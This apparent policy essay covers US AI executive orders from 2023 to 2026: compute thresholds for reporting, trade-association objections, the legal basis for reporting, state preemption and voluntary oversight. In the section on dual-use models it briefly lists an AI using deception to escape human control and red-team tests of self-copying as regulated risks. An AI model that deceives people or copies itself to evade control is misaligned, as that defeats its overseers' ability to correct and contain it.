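Trump's revocation on 20 January 2025 ended the order's instructions but did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under them. Three days later he told officials to review that work and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. In *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot*, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025) described his first moves as a turn toward "relentless innovation".

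The requirement to report large training runs lapsed, as did the White House AI Council, where cabinet secretaries and heads of regulatory agencies had discussed the order. The OMB guidance stayed in force until it was replaced in April. In May, Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the rules for screening purchases of synthetic genetic material.

Other work, including the research computing pilot, continued because the new administration had a use for it. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which Prabhakar had called fundamental to getting AI right, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept testing models under agreements with their developers. The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule stayed in force because it did not depend on the order.

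### Should states act in the meantime?

As states began to write their own AI laws, the dispute moved to preemption, federal action that stops states from making or enforcing rules on a subject. In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) called it a "ticking time bomb". The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the idea to return and noted that Trump's AI Action Plan had endorsed a more limited version.

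That November, a draft executive order leaked that would punish states for regulating AI. In *'Huge red flag'*, Prabhakar told Fast Company that the federal government had not taken "even the minimal actions" to protect children from AI, despite broad support in both parties. She said that telling states to leave the matter to Washington while opposing every federal measure "just makes no sense whatsoever".

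Her logic is sound, but she overstated the facts. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act six months earlier, and it protects children as well as adults. Her successor, Kratsios, also asked Congress for a federal standard two months later, so the administration did not oppose every federal law. Her argument works better as an objection to blocking state laws before Congress passes a federal standard, because that would leave people with neither state nor federal protection.

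Trump signed the final order in December 2025. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. Thierer and Kevin Frazier also argued for a national approach in the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, rejecting comparisons between AI and ordinary goods such as pencils. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so one large state's rule can affect users everywhere.

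A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, although The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* describes the order as having "limited state regulation". The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, threatened some states' broadband money and called for a proposal to Congress that would preempt many state laws, but not those on child safety. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak national law could have the same effect as a moratorium.

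States kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, according to Fox News. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Their similarity weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, at least for the most advanced models, but not for the many state laws on hiring, insurance and chatbots.

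### The accord of September 2026

Trump's White House has since used voluntary commitments, as Biden's did. On 29 September 2026 it announced a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

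These promises are easier to check than most of the 2023 ones, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the market pressure that Prabhakar described in 2023 remains. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

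## What did companies object to in the compute thresholds and reporting rules, and how did she answer?

Unlike the 2026 accord, part of the 2023 order was mandatory for AI companies. Companies training the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters had to report to the Commerce Department. Trade associations complained mostly about paperwork and the security of company secrets, while other critics objected to the compute threshold that triggered reporting and the law behind the requirement. Prabhakar defended the requirement as a way for the government to know about new frontier models, but she thought computing power was only one source of AI's capabilities and risks.

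### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that were good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily become so. These tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and using deception to escape human control.

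A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will fit this description, but it can estimate how much computing the training will take. The order set thresholds in arithmetic operations, which applied until Commerce wrote its own conditions, which it then had to keep up to date.

| Who had to report | Compute threshold |
|---|---|
| Developers of models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
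| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Owners of a computing cluster in a single data centre | A capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast links between the machines |

At full speed, a cluster at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed it would need about 29 days. The same cluster could pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes at full speed. The order set that threshold a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model could do harm if trained on genetic data.

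Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both the training and the parameters. They also had to report red-teaming results and what they had done about any problems. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, a company had to report only the tests it had run, for instance on biological weapons or on whether a model could copy itself. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

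The reporting rules were mandatory, though people sometimes describe the whole order as voluntary. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies, and Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. But Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model.

### The 2024 proposal

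In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large new cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

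The proposal kept the order's main threshold but changed some details. It left models trained on biological sequences to a separate survey. It no longer required a cluster to be in a single data centre, but raised the minimum speed of the links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau thought that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced, were above the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* warned clients that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

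Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began.

### Paperwork and secrets

Three trade associations commented on the proposal in October 2024: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Their main complaint was that four reports a year were too many. The Chamber wanted one, and CCIA and SIIA would have accepted one or two. CCIA and SIIA also wanted consistent rules for counting operations, since different methods could give different totals for the same model. None asked Commerce to abolish or raise the threshold, and SIIA praised the order's balance between safety and competitiveness.

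All three also thought the bureau had underestimated the work. They divided its estimate of 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, and said their members expected to spend much more. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need contributions from lawyers and from the people who ran the computers, trained and tested the models, and forecast customers' demand. It called 333 hours the bureau's maximum, but 333 was the minimum, because the bureau expected at most 15 companies to report. If only five had to report, the same total would allow 1,000 hours each.

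Still, the burden was small for companies of this size. Even if the bureau's estimate was ten times too low, a company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees to do the work. At Brookings in July 2024, Prabhakar put the cost of computing for the leading models "in the billion dollar range". Few start-ups could afford 10²⁶ operations in 2024, though SIIA worried about them too. The associations' requests for clarity were more persuasive. For instance, they could not tell whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still using.

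The complaint about security was stronger. The bureau was asking for some of the industry's most sensitive information and wanted companies to begin by emailing it. SIIA suggested a secure portal instead. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the bureau to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether it would. At the March 2024 hearing where Thierer testified, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give foreign spies a "target list".

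Mace also said that firms would have to share their "crown jewel secrets" every day, according to the R Street Institute's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*. This was an exaggeration, because the order required "ongoing" rather than daily reports, and companies had to describe how they protected their models' parameters, not hand the parameters over. But she had good reason to worry, because hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before. Under the proposal, the reports would be confidential under the Defense Production Act, which would stop officials from publishing them but would not stop a hacker.

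Some comments came from people who did not represent companies. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) asked for changes to keep the rule from stifling open-source AI. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the proposal as a "promising first step" in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

### Did the president have the power?

Republicans and free-market groups made the legal objection more often than the trade associations did. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chilson told the same House hearing that the Defense Production Act could not support section 4.2. He argued that the act exists to increase production for defence, whereas the order would mainly produce "reams of filings". He added that the president could not use the act to make law in place of Congress, which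 was already considering dozens of AI bills, and that the act was meant for emergencies and there was none. In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican helping to draft AI legislation, also denied that there was an emergency. Chilson did not think the whole order was unlawful, and accepted that the president could direct the government's own use of AI.

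The bureau answered that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know how many American companies were building them, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could disable them. The act expressly allows the president to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the passage the bureau quoted does not mention an emergency.

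This is a reasonable basis for a survey, and a better one than Chilson acknowledged. It is a less convincing basis for permanent quarterly reports, or for asking whether a model could be used to influence events online, which has little to do with supplying the armed forces. The order ended before any court ruled on the issue.

Some critics also feared that reports would lead to licences. Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary in February 2024 that the act did not allow the government to "gatekeep" new technologies, as Mace put it. A licensing agency would certainly find a list of developers and their plans useful. But the government would have needed a further legal power to refuse anyone permission, and section 4.2 did not claim one. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who testified alongside Thierer, argued more generally that a new power is hard to take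 back once a president has claimed it, and that a later president may use it for purposes its first supporters dislike.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

The bureau said that all or virtually all existing models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This suggests that the order's drafters set the threshold just above what developers had already built, rather than at a point where they knew models became dangerous. In July 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a measure of risk, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the idea of limiting "how much math you're allowed to do". His complaint does not apply to the 2023 order, which did not limit anyone's computing.

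Supporters of thresholds mostly concede that they are crude. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them "one tool among many" and want regulators to combine them with other measures, such as capability tests. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a threshold can pick out the few that deserve a closer look. It also spares small developers from having to test their models just to find out whether they are covered, as they would have had to if the duty had depended on dangerous capabilities alone.

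A fixed threshold works less well over time. As computing gets cheaper, it covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, which would give officials a lot of reports to read. The threshold also misses more models that are just as capable as those it was meant to cover.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes much less computing than training the large one did. Someone else can adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it originally. A model can also do better by using more computing on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers adding this computing to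 the total, but points out that whether a model was covered would then depend on how people used it.

### What Prabhakar said about capability and control

Prabhakar did not address these complaints when she spoke at Carnegie two weeks after Biden signed the order, or when The Verge asked her about controlling AI models. Her likely answer can only be inferred from what she said about the purpose of the reporting duty and about risk in general.

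At Carnegie, Prabhakar spent one sentence on the reporting duty, saying that monitoring very large uses of computing would give the government "awareness when a new frontier AI model is being trained" (Cuéllar and Prabhakar). This modest aim is a fair reply to the complaint that the threshold was arbitrary. A tax authority also has to pick an income above which people must file a return, and nobody thinks people just above it are especially likely to cheat. But wanting awareness doesn't explain why companies had to report every quarter, and it doesn't answer the objection about email security.

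In the interview that The Verge published in July 2024, she said that people were having a "somewhat oversimplified conversation" about where AI's capabilities came from. They talked mainly about scale, meaning more data and more computing. She wanted them to consider two other things as well:

- **The kind of data.** A model trained on biological, scientific or administrative data can do things that a chatbot cannot, and brings different risks. At Brookings she gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold.
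- **The system around the model.** Nobody uses a model by itself. It may be part of a chatbot, a self-driving car or a missile, and what matters then is "what actions ensue from the output of a model".

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is based only on scale. The lower threshold for biological sequences is also based partly on the kind of data, but section 4.2 doesn't cover the system around a model, so a small, old model could control a power station without anyone having to report it. Prabhakar probably saw the thresholds as a way to watch one source of risk and expected rules about particular uses to deal with the others. SIIA made a related point when it told the bureau that developers often had to build safeguards into the application as well as the model.

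She also distinguished regulating what people do with AI, which existing laws already did in part, from controlling the technology itself, which she told The Verge was "not like controlling nuclear materials". She gave cybersecurity as an example of how control could also do harm, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people trying to fix them.

A duty to report does neither of these things, so her doubts about controlling models are not an objection to it. They do imply that the government could do only a limited amount with a report. If a developer disclosed that its model was very good at finding software flaws, officials could warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but they could not recall the model once the developer had published it.

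### Her own evidence on falling costs

In the Carnegie speech in which she praised the monitoring, Prabhakar also gave some of the best evidence against a fixed threshold. She said the AI company MosaicML had spent only $450,000 to train a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million. She explained that better engineering and algorithms let developers train models with less computing and data. Other people were adapting openly published models to specialised tasks, such as answering questions about Indian law, for as little as $100. She concluded that policy had to reflect the fact that AI was "widely available and spreading fast".

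We cannot calculate exactly how much less computing MosaicML used from those prices, because chips also became cheaper. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. If the order had still been in force in October 2026 with the same threshold, a developer could have used less than half a percent of the computing to match a model that only just triggered the reporting duty in 2023, and would not have had to report the new model.

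The most advanced developers have not always used the savings to train even larger models, which the government would still have heard about. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The original threshold would therefore have missed some of the models that Prabhakar wanted the government to know about.

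Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had usually been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, the forecast of 81 models by 2028 may be too high as well. Such errors by outsiders also strengthen the case for some kind of reporting. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company at the frontier needs a great deal of it even if no single model uses 10²⁶ operations. The duty to report clusters might therefore have stayed useful for longer than the duty to report models.

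Commerce could have changed the threshold, but it would have had to choose between two aims. The bureau said updates might limit how many more companies had to report, which implied raising the threshold. Keeping up with more efficient training would have meant lowering it and requiring smaller companies to report.

### The order of June 2026

Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. It encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, and to give some operators of critical infrastructure limited early access, according to Defense One (2026). Those operators could use the time to fix flaws before attackers could use the same model.

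The new executive order applies to "covered frontier models". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that it provides for a classified government review of frontier models. Reviewers can look at what a model does, which is closer to the risk than a count of operations. But outsiders cannot check a classified judgement the way anyone could read the 2023 threshold and work out whether it applied to them.

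Access is voluntary, partly because of objections like those of 2024. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly out of concern that it would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese models. Defense One says the industry had complained of overregulation. The final version also forbids agencies from requiring a licence or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Voluntary access also avoids the argument about the Defense Production Act.

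Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concluded that the administration wanted "visibility" into advanced AI without a formal approval process, which is very close to the "awareness" Prabhakar wanted in 2023. Trump's order asks for much more than hers did, since officials can try the model itself rather than only read about it, but developers can refuse.
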